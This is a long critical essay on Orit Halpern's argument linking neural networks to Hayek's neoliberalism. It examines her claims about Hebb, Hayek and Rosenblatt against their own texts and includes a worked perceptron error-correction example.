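# Orit Halpern's "The Future Will Not Be Calculated": neural nets, Hayek and neoliberalism

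## The essay and its argument

Orit Halpern's essay *The Future Will Not Be Calculated: Neural Nets, Neo-liberalism, and Reactionary Politics* (2022) is a history of two ideas. One is the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units that learns from examples by changing the strength of the connections between them. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence runs on such networks. The other is that an economy does best when its planners leave it to the market. Halpern argues that both rest on the same picture of intelligence, in which a network with nobody in charge learns things that none of its members could learn alone.

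Halpern, a historian of science and computing, holds the chair of Digital Cultures and Societal Change at Technische Universität Dresden. Her work combines the history of science, computing and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) with design, according to *AI, Neo-Liberal Economics and Reactionary Politics* (2025), Dartmouth's page for a lecture she gave there.

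Halpern tells the story mainly through three men. Donald Hebb was a Canadian psychologist who proposed in 1949 that brains learn by strengthening connections between neurons. Friedrich Hayek was an Austrian-born economist, famous for his case against central planning, who also wrote a book on the mind. Frank Rosenblatt was an American psychologist who invented the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that he first described in 1957.

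### Publication

The essay fills pages 334 to 359 of *Critical Inquiry*, volume 48, number 2 (Winter 2022), a special issue titled "Surplus Data" that Halpern edited with Patrick Jagoda, Jeffrey West Kirkwood and Leif Weatherby. In the introduction, whose opening appears in NYU Humanities' *Surplus Data* (2022), the editors write that "big" no longer describes the quantity of data, because there is now a surplus and the growth in quantity has become a change in kind. They are unconvinced by Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who announced in 2008 that enormous data sets were making the scientific method obsolete because correlations would replace theories. The editors remark that theory has survived its apparent death before.

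Other contributors approached the same dispute differently. *Data as Symbolic Form* (2022), for instance, criticizes the habit of treating data as reality itself rather than as a way of representing it, and its main case is the early charts and unpublished fiction of W. E. B. Du Bois. Halpern's contribution places Anderson's announcement in a longer history. In a later version of the argument, *Financializing Intelligence* (2023), Halpern connects the demand for ever larger data sets with a refusal of "representation" that she finds in both Hayek and Rosenblatt. On this view, a system does not need to contain a picture of the world as long as it responds to the world well.

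### Neoliberalism, genealogy and the calculation debate

Neoliberalism is a school of economic and political thought, which Hayek helped found, that relies on markets rather than state planning to coordinate society. Scholars disagree about where to begin in describing it. The geographer David Harvey, in a definition that The Society Pages quotes, begins with economic practice: neoliberals hold that people fare best when institutions give the greatest room to entrepreneurial freedom. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski begins with knowledge. In *Hell is Truth Seen Too Late* (2017), he complains that writers on neoliberalism are unwilling to treat it first as a set of doctrines about what people can know, which a political programme then put to use. Halpern cites Mirowski's work and also starts from knowledge. Some of the likeness she finds between neoliberalism and neural networks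 comes from this definition, because a theory of knowledge is much easier to compare with a neural network than a policy on tariffs or trade unions would be.

A genealogy is a history that shows how a present way of thinking was assembled from earlier ideas and practices, without claiming that one simply caused the next. This sense of the word comes from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. Halpern applies the term to her own work, and *The Smartness Mandate*, a book she wrote with the literary scholar Robert Mitchell, is an example. It is about "smartness", the ideal behind smart cities, in which sensors, data and learning algorithms let a system keep adjusting to whatever happens. In *Rethinking Smartness*, a short essay about the book, Halpern and Mitchell (2023) report an "uncanny resonance" between smartness and the neoliberal idea of the market, which they say is not a coincidence.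 But they also insist that the two genealogies "are not identical", and they warn against seeing smartness as neoliberalism in disguise, a view they attribute to the writer Naomi Klein. Halpern's kind of genealogy can therefore show that two ideas developed together without settling whether they must remain linked.

The socialist calculation debate was an argument among economists over whether a planner could do by calculation what market prices do. Ludwig von Mises opened it in 1920 by arguing that a state that abolished the markets for land, machines and raw materials would have no prices for them, and so could not tell a thrifty use of steel from a wasteful one. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. Hayek replied in 1945 that no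 single mind holds all the facts needed to find the best use of resources. They exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people, a claim known as dispersed knowledge. He granted that if one mind did hold them all, the problem would be one of logic. Lange later remarked that an electronic computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second, but this does not answer Hayek's objection, because somebody would still have to collect the facts and enter them.

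The title of Halpern's essay may well allude to this debate. She does not explain the title in the abstract or in the 2023 and 2025 versions, so this is an interpretation, but in both versions she quotes Hayek's sentence that the data for "the economic calculus" are never given to one mind. A future that depends on such data cannot be calculated in advance. The title may also echo Gil Scott-Heron's song "The Revolution Will Not Be Televised", which would give it a second, more defiant sense, that the future remains open to political action. Both senses fit the argument, because Halpern describes the neoliberal belief that nobody can calculate the future but does not want that belief to justify leaving the future to markets and machines.

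### The four claims

The abstract of the essay is only four sentences long, but it contains a chain of claims that differ a good deal in kind.

1. Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt all held that networks learn what individual units cannot. This is a claim about what three authors believed, and their books can confirm or refute it. The "units" are not alike, however. In a brain or a perceptron the unit is a neuron or a switch, which has no opinions for the network to overrule. In a market the unit is a person.

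2. Minds, machines and economies could therefore adapt without government. The weight falls on "therefore". A network might well discover things that no member knows and still need someone to choose its goals, notice its mistakes or compensate those whom it harms. "Government" is also doing double duty here. Applied to minds and machines it can only mean a directing centre of some kind, while applied to economies it means, among other things, the state.

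3. The three men were symptoms of a wider change, between the 1950s and the 1970s, in how people understood reason, decision and freedom in relation to the state and technology. Here the claim is no longer about three authors but about a period, and it needs evidence from well beyond their books.

4. This history underpins present relations between machine learning, neoliberal economics and reactionary politics, that is, politics that seeks to reverse or block movements for equality. It is the largest of the four claims and the one that gives the essay its subtitle.

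Halpern has worded the second claim in different ways. A year before the essay, she and Johannes Bruder published a forerunner of it, *Optimal Brain Damage* (Bruder and Halpern 2021), on brains, neural networks and models of the COVID-19 pandemic. It has almost the same sentence about networks accomplishing what "individual neurons or subjects" cannot, but in it minds, machines and economies "should therefore be governed" so that they adapt and cope with surprises. In the 2022 essay they can evolve "without government". In the abstract of a talk she gave at the University of Copenhagen (*Forum Lectures #28*), they "should therefore be integrated".

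These are three different conclusions from one premise. The 2021 version describes a style of governing in which the authorities stop giving orders to individuals and look after the health of the network. The 2022 version leaves out governing. The 2021 wording is arguably safer, since a market needs courts and contracts, a neural network needs engineers, and it is hard to find a working example of either without any governing. But it leads less directly to the politics of the fourth claim, where hostility to state action is the main point.

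### Symptom and cause

The rest of the argument depends on how one reads the word "symptoms". A symptom is evidence of a condition but does not cause it. If Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt were symptoms, the change in ideas of reason and freedom would probably have happened without them, and they are useful to historians because they show it clearly. Whether Rosenblatt had read Hayek would not matter very much, since both could have reflected the same change independently.

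A claim that they were causes would need quite different evidence. It would have to show that an idea passed from one man to the next, that it influenced the second man's thinking, and that later engineers or politicians got it from him.

Halpern's texts claim both that Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt responded to the same climate and that they drew on one another. Bruder and Halpern call the new models of networked systems "symptomatic of a broader cultural change", and illustrate its breadth with two people outside the trio, the organization theorist Herbert Simon and the designer Buckminster Fuller. Halpern and Mitchell likewise write that some of the same developments in computer science, psychology and evolutionary theory inspired both Hayek and Rosenblatt in the 1950s and 1960s, but add in brackets that Rosenblatt "in turn drew on Hayek". The 2023 version goes further, stating that Hayek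 inherited his idea of intelligence "directly" from Hebb. The two claims are compatible, but a citation by Rosenblatt is evidence only that he read the work he cited, so the shared climate has to be shown separately.

The verb "underpins" in the fourth claim raises the same difficulty about the present. It could mean only that the history helps people understand why machine learning, free-market economics and certain kinds of right-wing politics now turn up together, or, more strongly, that their present alliance rests on these ideas and would be weaker without them. Halpern's project page, TU Dresden's *Speculative History of AI*, is closer to the stronger meaning. According to the page, "the ideology and technology of self-organization" (order that arises from many interacting parts without a director) underpins machine learning itself, and the result is harm to the civil rights of women,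 Black people, queer people and others. This goes further than the 2022 abstract, and establishing it would require evidence about how particular systems are built and used.

Halpern and Mitchell offer one link between markets and machines that goes beyond analogy. They write that smart technologies often use prices to set the "weights" in learning algorithms, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. They give no example, and most neural networks learn their weights by correcting errors on training data, without using prices. Still, this is the right sort of evidence to look for, because a shared mechanism would connect markets to machines more firmly than an analogy does.

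### Later versions

Halpern has reworked the argument several times since 2022, and the versions differ most in what they place beside the three thinkers.

*Financializing Intelligence* (*e-flux Architecture*, March 2023) extends the argument to finance. It opens with the economist Fischer Black, who argued in 1986 that "noise", meaning trade on bad or irrelevant information, makes financial markets possible. Halpern then returns to Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt before turning to the Black-Scholes model of 1973, a formula for pricing options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price). She treats the formula as an extension of the same assumptions about networks and ignorance. She concludes that computer systems are programmed, "and therefore planned", so the arrangements that people take for nature are intentional and open to change.

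Two years later, Halpern gave the text a different frame and published it as a book chapter with ICI Berlin Press. In *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, Halpern (2025) begins in 1997, when the New York Stock Exchange hired the architects Asymptote to design a virtual-reality trading floor. In the mock-ups, numbers move and money changes hands, but there are no people on the floor. Halpern reads this as a picture of the market as an intelligence that decides on its own, and she coins the phrase "financialization of cognition" for the remaking of human attention and decision-making on the model of finance. She closes by returning to Asymptote and expressing the hope that architecture might yet produce relations "other than those of capital".

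The Dartmouth lecture, which the college filmed on 14 May 2025, moved the emphasis back to artificial intelligence and contemporary politics. So did *The Ideology of the Neural Network*, a 22-page paper published in the journal *Human Computation* in March 2026. The paper still discusses finance, but its focus has shifted to the neural network as the figure that carries ideas from human biology into the organization of technical and economic systems.

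The politics Halpern connects to neural networks have also changed between versions. The 2022 abstract refers only to "reactionary politics" and names no movement. The 2023 and 2025 versions focus on opposition to affirmative action and other state remedies for inequality. The 2026 paper focuses on the alt-right, a loose and largely online far-right movement that took shape in the United States in the 2010s. These are different opponents of equality with different attitudes to markets, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Throughout, Halpern has hoped that the technology can be put to other uses. She wants the history in the 2026 paper to help people contest and reimagine "intelligence" for the sake of a more equitable AI, which would make little sense if she thought neural networks were reactionary by nature.

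## How networks learn in Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt

Hebb, Hayek and Rosenblatt share an idea that Halpern calls networked intelligence, meaning intelligence that belongs to a whole network and not to any one of its members. Hebb found it in nerve cells, Rosenblatt in a machine modelled on them, and Hayek in both nerve cells and markets. But each man explained differently how a network changes with experience, and the differences affect how much we can learn about an economy from a theory of neurons.

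### Strengthening connections

Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) assumed that use changes these junctions. If cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change occurs in one or both cells, and A becomes better at firing B. Psychologists now call this Hebbian learning. The popular summary, "cells that fire together wire together", leaves out Hebb's condition that A must help to fire B, not just be active at the same time.

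Hebb also suggested a mechanism, the growth of small swellings where A's fibre touches B. A neuron usually fires only when several fibres excite it at about the same time. With the swellings, three fibres might be enough to make B fire where four had been needed before. He admitted that he had no direct evidence for this growth and said that the rest of his theory did not depend on it.

Growth takes time, however, and people can remember some things after a single brief experience. Hebb therefore proposed that memory has two stages. At first, activity circulates in a closed loop of cells, which holds the memory briefly and gives the slower structural change time to happen. With repetition, the loop becomes a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that can stay active briefly after the stimulus ends.

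Halpern illustrates the theory with a baby learning to see cats. The first cat fires a group of neurons in the baby's brain. Later cats fire many of the same neurons, and the connections among them grow stronger until any cat fires much the same group. As Bruder and Halpern explain, the brain has stored a pattern of connections that a cat sets off, rather than an image of every cat. The memory lies in the combination of neurons, which do not have to be side by side. Hebb pointed out that activity in the first visual area of the cortex still follows the layout of the retina, but that further on, the cells responding to a particular sight are scattered among others that have nothing to do with it.

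Nobody has to direct any of this. The baby does need another person, though, to learn that the animal is called a cat.

### Dispersed knowledge and the price of tin

In a market, the members of the network are people. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, based his argument for dispersed knowledge on passing, local facts rather than scientific knowledge, which he conceded a committee of well-chosen experts might hold best. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week. Statistics leave out such facts because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters to a decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot".

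But the man on the spot knows very little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer too, so the people who use it economize, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for the substitute and to everything made from any of them. Hardly anyone involved needs to know why tin became scarcer. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people could move in the right direction without an order from anybody. He did not think they would move perfectly, and he noted that more rigid prices guide people less well.

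Halpern describes the market as a network that produces knowledge beyond the reach of individuals, which is fair in the sense that any one trader sees only part of the information. Hayek's claim was a little more modest, because he thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the same solution as the market.

Halpern also writes that Hayek believed human beings to be "incapable of reason", but this does not fit his 1945 essay well. The people in it have a narrow view but are good at their jobs, and nearly all of them know something useful that nobody else does. Hayek even insisted that they plan, defining competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons". His market works because its members are intelligent, but nobody would explain a brain by saying that its neurons are intelligent.

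### The nervous system as a classifier

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek set out a theory of the individual mind that he had first drafted as a student in Vienna around 1920, long before his essay on markets. The theory tried to explain why nerve impulses from the eye and the ear, which are physically much alike, give rise to colours in one case and sounds in the other. The physicist Ernst Mach had described experience as built from elementary sensations, each with its own quality. Hayek recalled in his preface that, while reading Mach, he suddenly realized that these elements were superfluous.

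Hayek explained perception by the connections between nerve impulses. If impulses from two receptors tend to set off the same further impulses, they are events of the same kind to the rest of the nervous system, while an impulse that sets off different ones is an event of another kind. If two impulses share only some of their effects, the person will experience them as similar. On this theory, an impulse has no quality apart from its place in the network, and to perceive something is to classify it. The connections come largely from experience, as impulses that occur together become linked. The neuroscientist Fuster (2018) credits both Hebb and Hayek with working out this idea in detail.

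In the 2023 version of the argument, Halpern holds that Hayek and Rosenblatt both refused "representation", which describes Rosenblatt more accurately than Hayek. Hayek did reject the idea that the mind holds copies of things. But *The Sensory Order* has a section on the gradual formation of a "map" that reproduces relations between events in the environment, and a map is a kind of representation, even if an incomplete one. Hebb likewise described the cell assembly as the simplest case of a "representative process", by which he meant an image or idea.

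### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, began with two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images, and anyone who knew the code could recover them, much as a photographer develops a negative. In the second, the brain stores only new connections, and a familiar stimulus follows the path that experience has opened. Rosenblatt took the second view, which he called "connectionist".

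The perceptron in its simplest form has three layers. Sensory units make up an artificial retina, and each is either on or off. Wires connect them at random to association units in the middle layer. Some wires excite an association unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to the response units, and the response unit that receives the strongest signal suppresses the others.

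At first, chance determines which response wins. The association units that were active then gain "value", Rosenblatt's word for the strength of the signal they send, so the same stimulus is more likely to produce the same response next time. Because each memory uses a large share of the association units, removing some of them weakens every memory slightly without destroying any.

The random wiring was deliberate. Many earlier theorists had described networks in symbolic logic, which required them to specify every connection. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, objected that a single wrong connection could disable some of these designs, while real brains seem to work without such precision. He knew only the general plan of his own model's wiring, so he used probability theory to work out how such a network would probably behave.

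An example is his condition for generalizing, that is, for recognizing new members of a class. Let Pₐ be the share of association units that an average stimulus activates. Take a unit that responds to one square, and let P₁₁ be the probability that it also responds to another square, and P₁₂ the probability that it responds to a circle. The perceptron can learn to do better than chance at recognizing squares if

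P₁₁ > Pₐ > P₁₂.

The perceptron eventually does as well on new squares as on those it was trained on, provided that squares have more units in common with one another than with circles. When Rosenblatt considered patterns of random dots, which had no real classes among them, the perceptron could memorize some patterns but do no better than chance on new ones. What it learns therefore depends on order in its surroundings as well as on its wiring.

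A network can do things that none of its units can do and still be far less capable than a person. Even in an orderly environment, the 1958 perceptron generally could not follow the instruction "name the object left of the square", though it could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of one on the right.

Rosenblatt compared three rules for changing the units' values. In the first, active units gain value. In the second, each group of units gains value at a constant rate, and the active units share the increase. The third, which he called the gamma system, comes closest to economic competition. Active units gain value and inactive units in the same group lose it, so the group's total stays the same. Rosenblatt imagined the cells competing for a limited supply of nutrients. This rule did best when some responses had received more training than others, partly because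 a response could not win just because it had accumulated more value through practice.

Still, this arrangement only weakly resembles a market. The cells don't bargain with each other. Both sides of a trade usually expect to benefit, but here whatever one cell gains another loses, which Rosenblatt called "parasitic gain".

### Learning from mistakes

Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whether or not the result is any use. Rosenblatt's 1962 book gives a good deal of space to another method, error correction, in which the network changes when it has made a mistake. A single unit is enough to show how it works. In modern notation, the unit fires (output 1) if

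w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and otherwise stays silent (output 0). The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and in a perceptron they would come from two association units. The weights are w₁ and w₂, and b sets how easily the unit fires. After an error, the trainer adds (target − output) times the input to each weight, and adds (target − output) to b.

Suppose that the unit should fire for (1,0) and for (0,1) but not for (0,0), and that all three numbers start at zero.

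| Round | Input | Target | Sum | Output | w₁, w₂, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The unit makes no mistakes in a third round, so it has learned the task in four corrections, with final values w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0. For the input (1,1), which was not in the training examples, the sum is 2 and the unit fires.

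Firing for (1,1) is right if the trainer wanted the unit to fire when at least one input is on, and wrong if the trainer wanted it to fire when exactly one is on. The three examples fit both rules. More training on them would not change the answer, because any weights that fit them must satisfy w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, with b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well, so the unit must fire for (1,1). Its answer comes partly from the examples and partly from the form of the unit, which a designer chose, and only someone with a purpose in mind can call it right or wrong.

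Halpern writes that present-day networks work on the principles of Hebb and Rosenblatt, and that repeated exposure trains groups of units to fire together. This description fits Hebb's rule better than it fits most present-day networks, which learn by more elaborate forms of error correction.

### Prices and weights

The best reason to compare markets with neural networks is that prices and weights both condense scattered information into a number. The price of tin reflects conditions in mines and factories that no buyer has visited, and a weight reflects many examples that the network no longer has. Hayek wrote that the index attached to a scarce resource "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing", because it depends on the resource's importance to everything else. A weight likewise means nothing outside its network. Weights also adjust in the worked example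 according to their own inputs and one shared error signal, similar to how a manufacturer responds to the state of the factory and the price of tin.

The comparison breaks down because only the people in a market have purposes of their own. When tin becomes expensive, a maker of cans uses less of it because she wants to stay in business, or she might buy more because she decides that the shortage will soon pass. A weight changes because a rule changes it. Prices also reflect what many different people want, though only as far as they can pay for it, while the weights in a trained network are adjusted towards an aim that someone else has set.

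Hayek introduced these numerical indices by imagining a single mind in control of a small economy, and argued that even this planner would need them. Their usefulness is therefore no argument for markets over planning. The error-correction rule looks less like a market than like Lange's planning board, which would have corrected its prices by trial and error. Hayek's objection to such a board does not apply to a trainer who already has the right answers.

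In the standard 1958 training procedure, the experimenter "forces" the perceptron to give the desired response. In a trial-and-error version, the experimenter rewards correct responses and punishes wrong ones. Rosenblatt wrote in his 1962 book that a perceptron is "never studied in isolation" but always as part of a system that includes an environment and an experimenter or control mechanism, which applies the rules for changing the perceptron's memory.

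A network can also learn without a teacher, because the control mechanism can be automatic. In 1958 Rosenblatt reported computer simulations in which a perceptron came to separate two dissimilar classes of stimuli although it received the same reinforcement whether it was right or wrong. For this to work, the units' values had to decay in proportion to their size. People had still chosen the stimuli and the decay rule, and decided that separating the two classes was worth doing.

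Modern supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, depends on people more directly. Halpern says that such networks improve by comparing their result "with the original input", but they usually compare it with a label that somebody has to supply. Halpern is right that a network can learn to identify cats without a definition of a cat. But in supervised learning somebody has first marked the pictures that contain cats, so it is hard to describe this as learning "without government".

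### The meanings of "population"

The word "population" can refer to both neurons and people, which makes the step from one to the other look shorter than it is. In the 2025 version of the argument, Halpern contrasts the individual, who encounters only a limited set of stimuli, with the perceptron, which can draw on the judgements and experiences of "large populations of humans". The footnote cites pages 19 and 20 of Rosenblatt's 1962 book.

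Those pages open section 2.3, in which Rosenblatt explains his preference for "genotypic" models of the brain. Instead of designing one exact network, the theorist sets some general rules and probabilities for the wiring, then studies the whole "class of systems" that they could produce. Rosenblatt does not call this class a population there. One could reasonably do so, but its members would be possible networks, not people. The probabilities concern how the networks are wired, not what people have judged or experienced.

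Elsewhere Halpern uses "population" for the many neurons inside one network, and Rosenblatt does support the argument for networked intelligence in this sense. He noted that nobody had ever shown a single nerve cell to possess memory, awareness or intelligence, and concluded that these properties presumably belong to the network of cells as a whole.

Halpern's sentence describes many current systems well. Language models, for instance, learn from text that millions of people wrote. But the source of their training data does not show that Rosenblatt thought of the perceptron as a way of pooling human experience.

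Scientists sometimes knowingly apply a theory of neurons to people. Bruder and Halpern discuss a case from 2020, in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues took a mathematical model of how populations of neurons respond to a stimulus and used it to model how a population of people responds to an epidemic. Anyone can test that model by comparing its forecasts with the number of infections. If the forecasts are good, people and neurons are alike in the respects that matter for the spread of a virus, but they may not be alike in the respects that matter for running an economy.

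## What Rosenblatt and Hayek took from others

Halpern has good evidence that Rosenblatt read Hayek and valued him. In his 1958 article, Rosenblatt called the work of Hebb and Hayek the "most suggestive" for his own theory. In his 1962 book, he added that their theories had "heavily influenced" his basic philosophical approach.

Rosenblatt's acknowledgement of Hayek was unusual for a psychologist. In an introduction to a later edition of Hayek's *The Sensory Order*, the economist Viktor Vanberg writes that psychologists and social scientists paid the book hardly any attention in its first decades, and that this changed only in the 1980s. Rosenblatt had singled it out more than twenty years earlier. He could hardly have been following a fashion, so the acknowledgement deserves to be taken seriously.

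### Rosenblatt's acknowledgements

Rosenblatt contrasted theorists who used symbolic logic to design brain-like machines with a group who had thought about real nervous systems in natural surroundings. The second group consisted of Hebb, Hayek, Peter Milner and John Eccles. He found their analysis "far from rigorous", and often could not tell whether the systems they described would work in a real brain. He therefore proposed to treat their work as hints about what to investigate. When he called Hebb and Hayek "suggestive", he was ranking them highest only as sources of such hints.

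Rosenblatt then named four people whose position he had built on: Hebb, Hayek, the cybernetician Ross Ashby, and Albert Uttley, who built a computer modelled on the conditioned reflex. He summarized the position in five assumptions, most of which describe features he built into the perceptron, such as its random wiring.

Rosenblatt did not say who had contributed which assumption. The one closest to Hayek's theory of perception is that similarity depends on both the shape of the stimulus and the perceiving system, which develops through contact with its environment. The assumption that activity can cause lasting changes in connections is closer to Hebb.

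In the 1962 book, Rosenblatt also called his model of the neuron a "direct descendant" of the one proposed by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. He credited the experiments of Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who had removed parts of rats' brains and found that memory loss depended more on how much tissue he removed than on its location. When Rosenblatt proposed the first perceptron, he was mainly looking for a mechanism that would explain such findings. His problem therefore came from Lashley, even if he later drew on Hayek to solve it.

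Rosenblatt names Lashley in the same sentence as Hebb and Hayek, but Bruder and Halpern end their quotation before Lashley's name. They also present the sentence as describing the concept of the perceptron, when Rosenblatt was describing his "basic philosophical approach". Their version makes Hayek one of two sources for the machine, rather than one of several people who shaped the thinking behind it.

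### Psychology without the economics

Rosenblatt seems to have used only Hayek's psychology. He listed Hayek among theorists of the nervous system, which suggests he drew on *The Sensory Order* rather than the essays on markets. None of the five assumptions concerns prices, planning or trade. If he borrowed anything from economics, it was most likely the competition between cells in the gamma system, but he cited no economist for it.

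Hayek's psychology might still have conveyed some of his economics to Rosenblatt, such as the belief that order can arise without a director. But Rosenblatt could also have found that belief in Hebb, whose cell assemblies form through experience and without a plan, so it would be hard to show that he learned it from Hayek instead.

*perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), which is half poetry and half biography, tells Rosenblatt's story without mentioning Hayek. It calls Hebb's book the "major inspiration" for the design of Rosenblatt's network. It also describes an earlier attempt by Nathaniel Rochester's group at IBM to put Hebb's theory on a computer. Rosenblatt found the group's results ambiguous and presented his own model as a variation on theirs. He also had an institutional connection to Hebb through Robert MacLeod, who sat on his doctoral committee at Cornell. MacLeod had come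 there from McGill University, where Hebb took over the chair he left.

Dobson and Mosteirin quote Halpern's 2022 essay with approval, so they had good reason to consider Hayek, but they don't mention him. This doesn't refute Rosenblatt's own words about Hayek, which a fuller biography ought to explain. But it suggests that Hayek was not essential to the perceptron, since they can account for it through Hebb, the engineers and the behaviourist psychology of reward and punishment.

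Rosenblatt did not share Hayek's politics either, as far as the record shows. His father, who died before Rosenblatt was born, was a socialist who had studied economics at Columbia University. In 1968 Rosenblatt campaigned for Eugene McCarthy, the Democratic senator who ran for president opposing the Vietnam War. As chair of a Cornell faculty committee, he argued that the university had "a moral obligation to help provide equality of education" to people deprived of it by race, poverty or social circumstances. He wanted Cornell to help them enter and stay.

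In Halpern's later versions, the neural network makes remedies much like this one look unnatural. Inventors do not control how others use their inventions, so Halpern could be right about the later use of the idea. Still, Rosenblatt is an unlikely person to have brought Hayek's politics into computing.

### Hebb and Hayek

The evidence that Hayek learned from Hebb is much weaker. Halpern writes that Hayek inherited "directly" from Hebb the idea of "environmental intelligence", her term for a market that processes data scattered throughout society. Yet she takes Hayek's version of the idea from his 1945 essay, and Hebb's book came out in 1949, according to her notes. Hebb had published earlier papers, but Halpern does not cite them here or show that Hayek had read them.

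The dates make it more plausible that Hebb's book influenced *The Sensory Order*, which appeared in 1952. It may have affected the final text, but it cannot have been the source of the theory, which Hayek had drafted around 1920, when Hebb was still in his teens. In the preface, Hayek recalled that the idea had come to him "as a very young man", before he had decided to become an economist.

In the same preface, Hayek describes Hebb's theory of sensation as similar to his own "in many respects", defers to the "much greater technical competence" of Hebb's work and hopes that the two books are "complementary". Bruder and Halpern quote this passage with two omissions. Hayek writes about Hebb as a rival who had reached much the same conclusions. In her 2025 chapter, Halpern instead presents a debt, with Hayek crediting Hebb for "a key model" of human cognition.

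Bruder and Halpern also suggest that Hayek saw in Hebb's theory a way to model self-organizing phenomena. In the quoted passage, however, Hayek says that he cares more about the general significance of such a theory than about its details, and he mentions neither markets nor self-organization.

Elsewhere in the preface, Hayek complained that psychologists used terms such as "representative processes" as if they described definite facts, when they stood for rather vague theories. Hebb had used that term for his cell assemblies. Hayek did not say whom he had in mind, so he may not have meant Hebb, but he clearly did not accept the psychology of his day uncritically.

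In his introduction to Hayek's book, Vanberg reports that Hebb sent Hayek a short letter acknowledging that they agreed in "general direction". The biologist John Z. Young also noticed the likeness, in a longer and more encouraging letter. In *Intentional Behaviour*, Josephine Klein describes Hebb in Canada and Hayek in Britain as working towards similar ends from very different psychological and philosophical traditions.

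Halpern could drop the claim about Hebb and still connect minds and markets, because Hayek worked on both. Vanberg argues that *The Sensory Order* is important to Hayek's social and economic thought. Hayek was less sure, or at least more modest, and wrote in its preface that his excursion into psychology had "little connexion" with his competence in another field. If Vanberg is right, the connection was Hayek's own and was well established before he could have read Hebb's book.

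Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher who writes on the history of AI, offered an alternative genealogy in 2021. He gives Hayek a prominent role as an early systematic theorist of connectionism but stresses how much Hayek owed to neurology and cybernetics. This fits the dates better than a line of influence from Hebb to Hayek. In this account, Hayek drew on science as well as contributing ideas to it.

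Cybernetics seems to have influenced Hayek's psychology more than his economics. According to Paul Lewis (2016), reading McCulloch and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, helped Hayek extend his theory of mind to purposeful action. Hayek took from them the idea of negative feedback, in which a system uses its errors to correct its course. But Lewis argues that Hayek was already familiar with the key elements of his account of the market.

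### Dartmouth and statistical separability

Two errors in Halpern's 2025 chapter make the lineage look tidier than it was. Halpern includes Rosenblatt among the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched artificial intelligence as a field, and calls his 1958 article his "initial Dartmouth paper". The article appeared in *Psychological Review*. Rosenblatt stated in its opening footnote that he had developed the theory at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with the sponsorship of the Office of Naval Research.

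The mistake matters because Rosenblatt distanced himself from artificial intelligence. In the preface to his 1962 book, he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventing intelligent devices was not his main concern. Dobson and Mosteirin suspect he was being defensive, since he had earlier promoted the perceptron for practical uses and the press had made extravagant claims for it. But he did come to the subject from psychology, which is why he was reading Hebb and Hayek.

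Halpern also writes that Rosenblatt attributed the theory of "statistical separability" to Hebb and Hayek. This was his name for the mathematical theory of how a randomly wired network can tell classes of stimuli apart. Rosenblatt presented it as his own and referred readers to his own earlier report. He added the mathematics because he thought the biological theorists, including Hebb and Hayek, lacked it. The confusion probably arose because he wrote on the same page that the perceptron rested on a position that Hebb, Hayek, Uttley and Ashby had worked out.

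### Navy funding

The Office of Naval Research began funding the perceptron in July 1957. Dobson and Mosteirin report that it spent $40,000 on the project in 1958 and, according to the newspapers, planned to spend $100,000 the next year. The military hoped such machines would interpret aerial photographs. Rosenblatt thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for computing time and an Air Force centre for its help with the Mark I, the first perceptron built as a machine.

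Public funding does not refute the idea of learning "without government", because that idea concerns how a network arrives at its answers. A government grant has no bearing on whether a central controller sets each connection.

The funding does count against a broader lesson someone might draw from the perceptron, that innovation does best when the state keeps out. Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that the Defense Department's priorities shaped early machine learning more than anything else did. Rosenblatt's work also suffered when those priorities changed. A 1969 law required military research to have a direct military use, and his colleagues recalled that his money "melted like summer snow".

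The Navy helped spread the vocabulary of self-organization. Marshall Yovits, who oversaw Rosenblatt's grant, disliked talk of "mechanical brains" and preferred to call the perceptron a "self-organizing system". He had taken the term from two researchers at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, and he used it to name a series of conferences for the Office of Naval Research. Rosenblatt was on the programme in 1960 and 1962. The Navy presumably promoted the study of these systems because it wanted to use them, not because it wanted the state to govern less.

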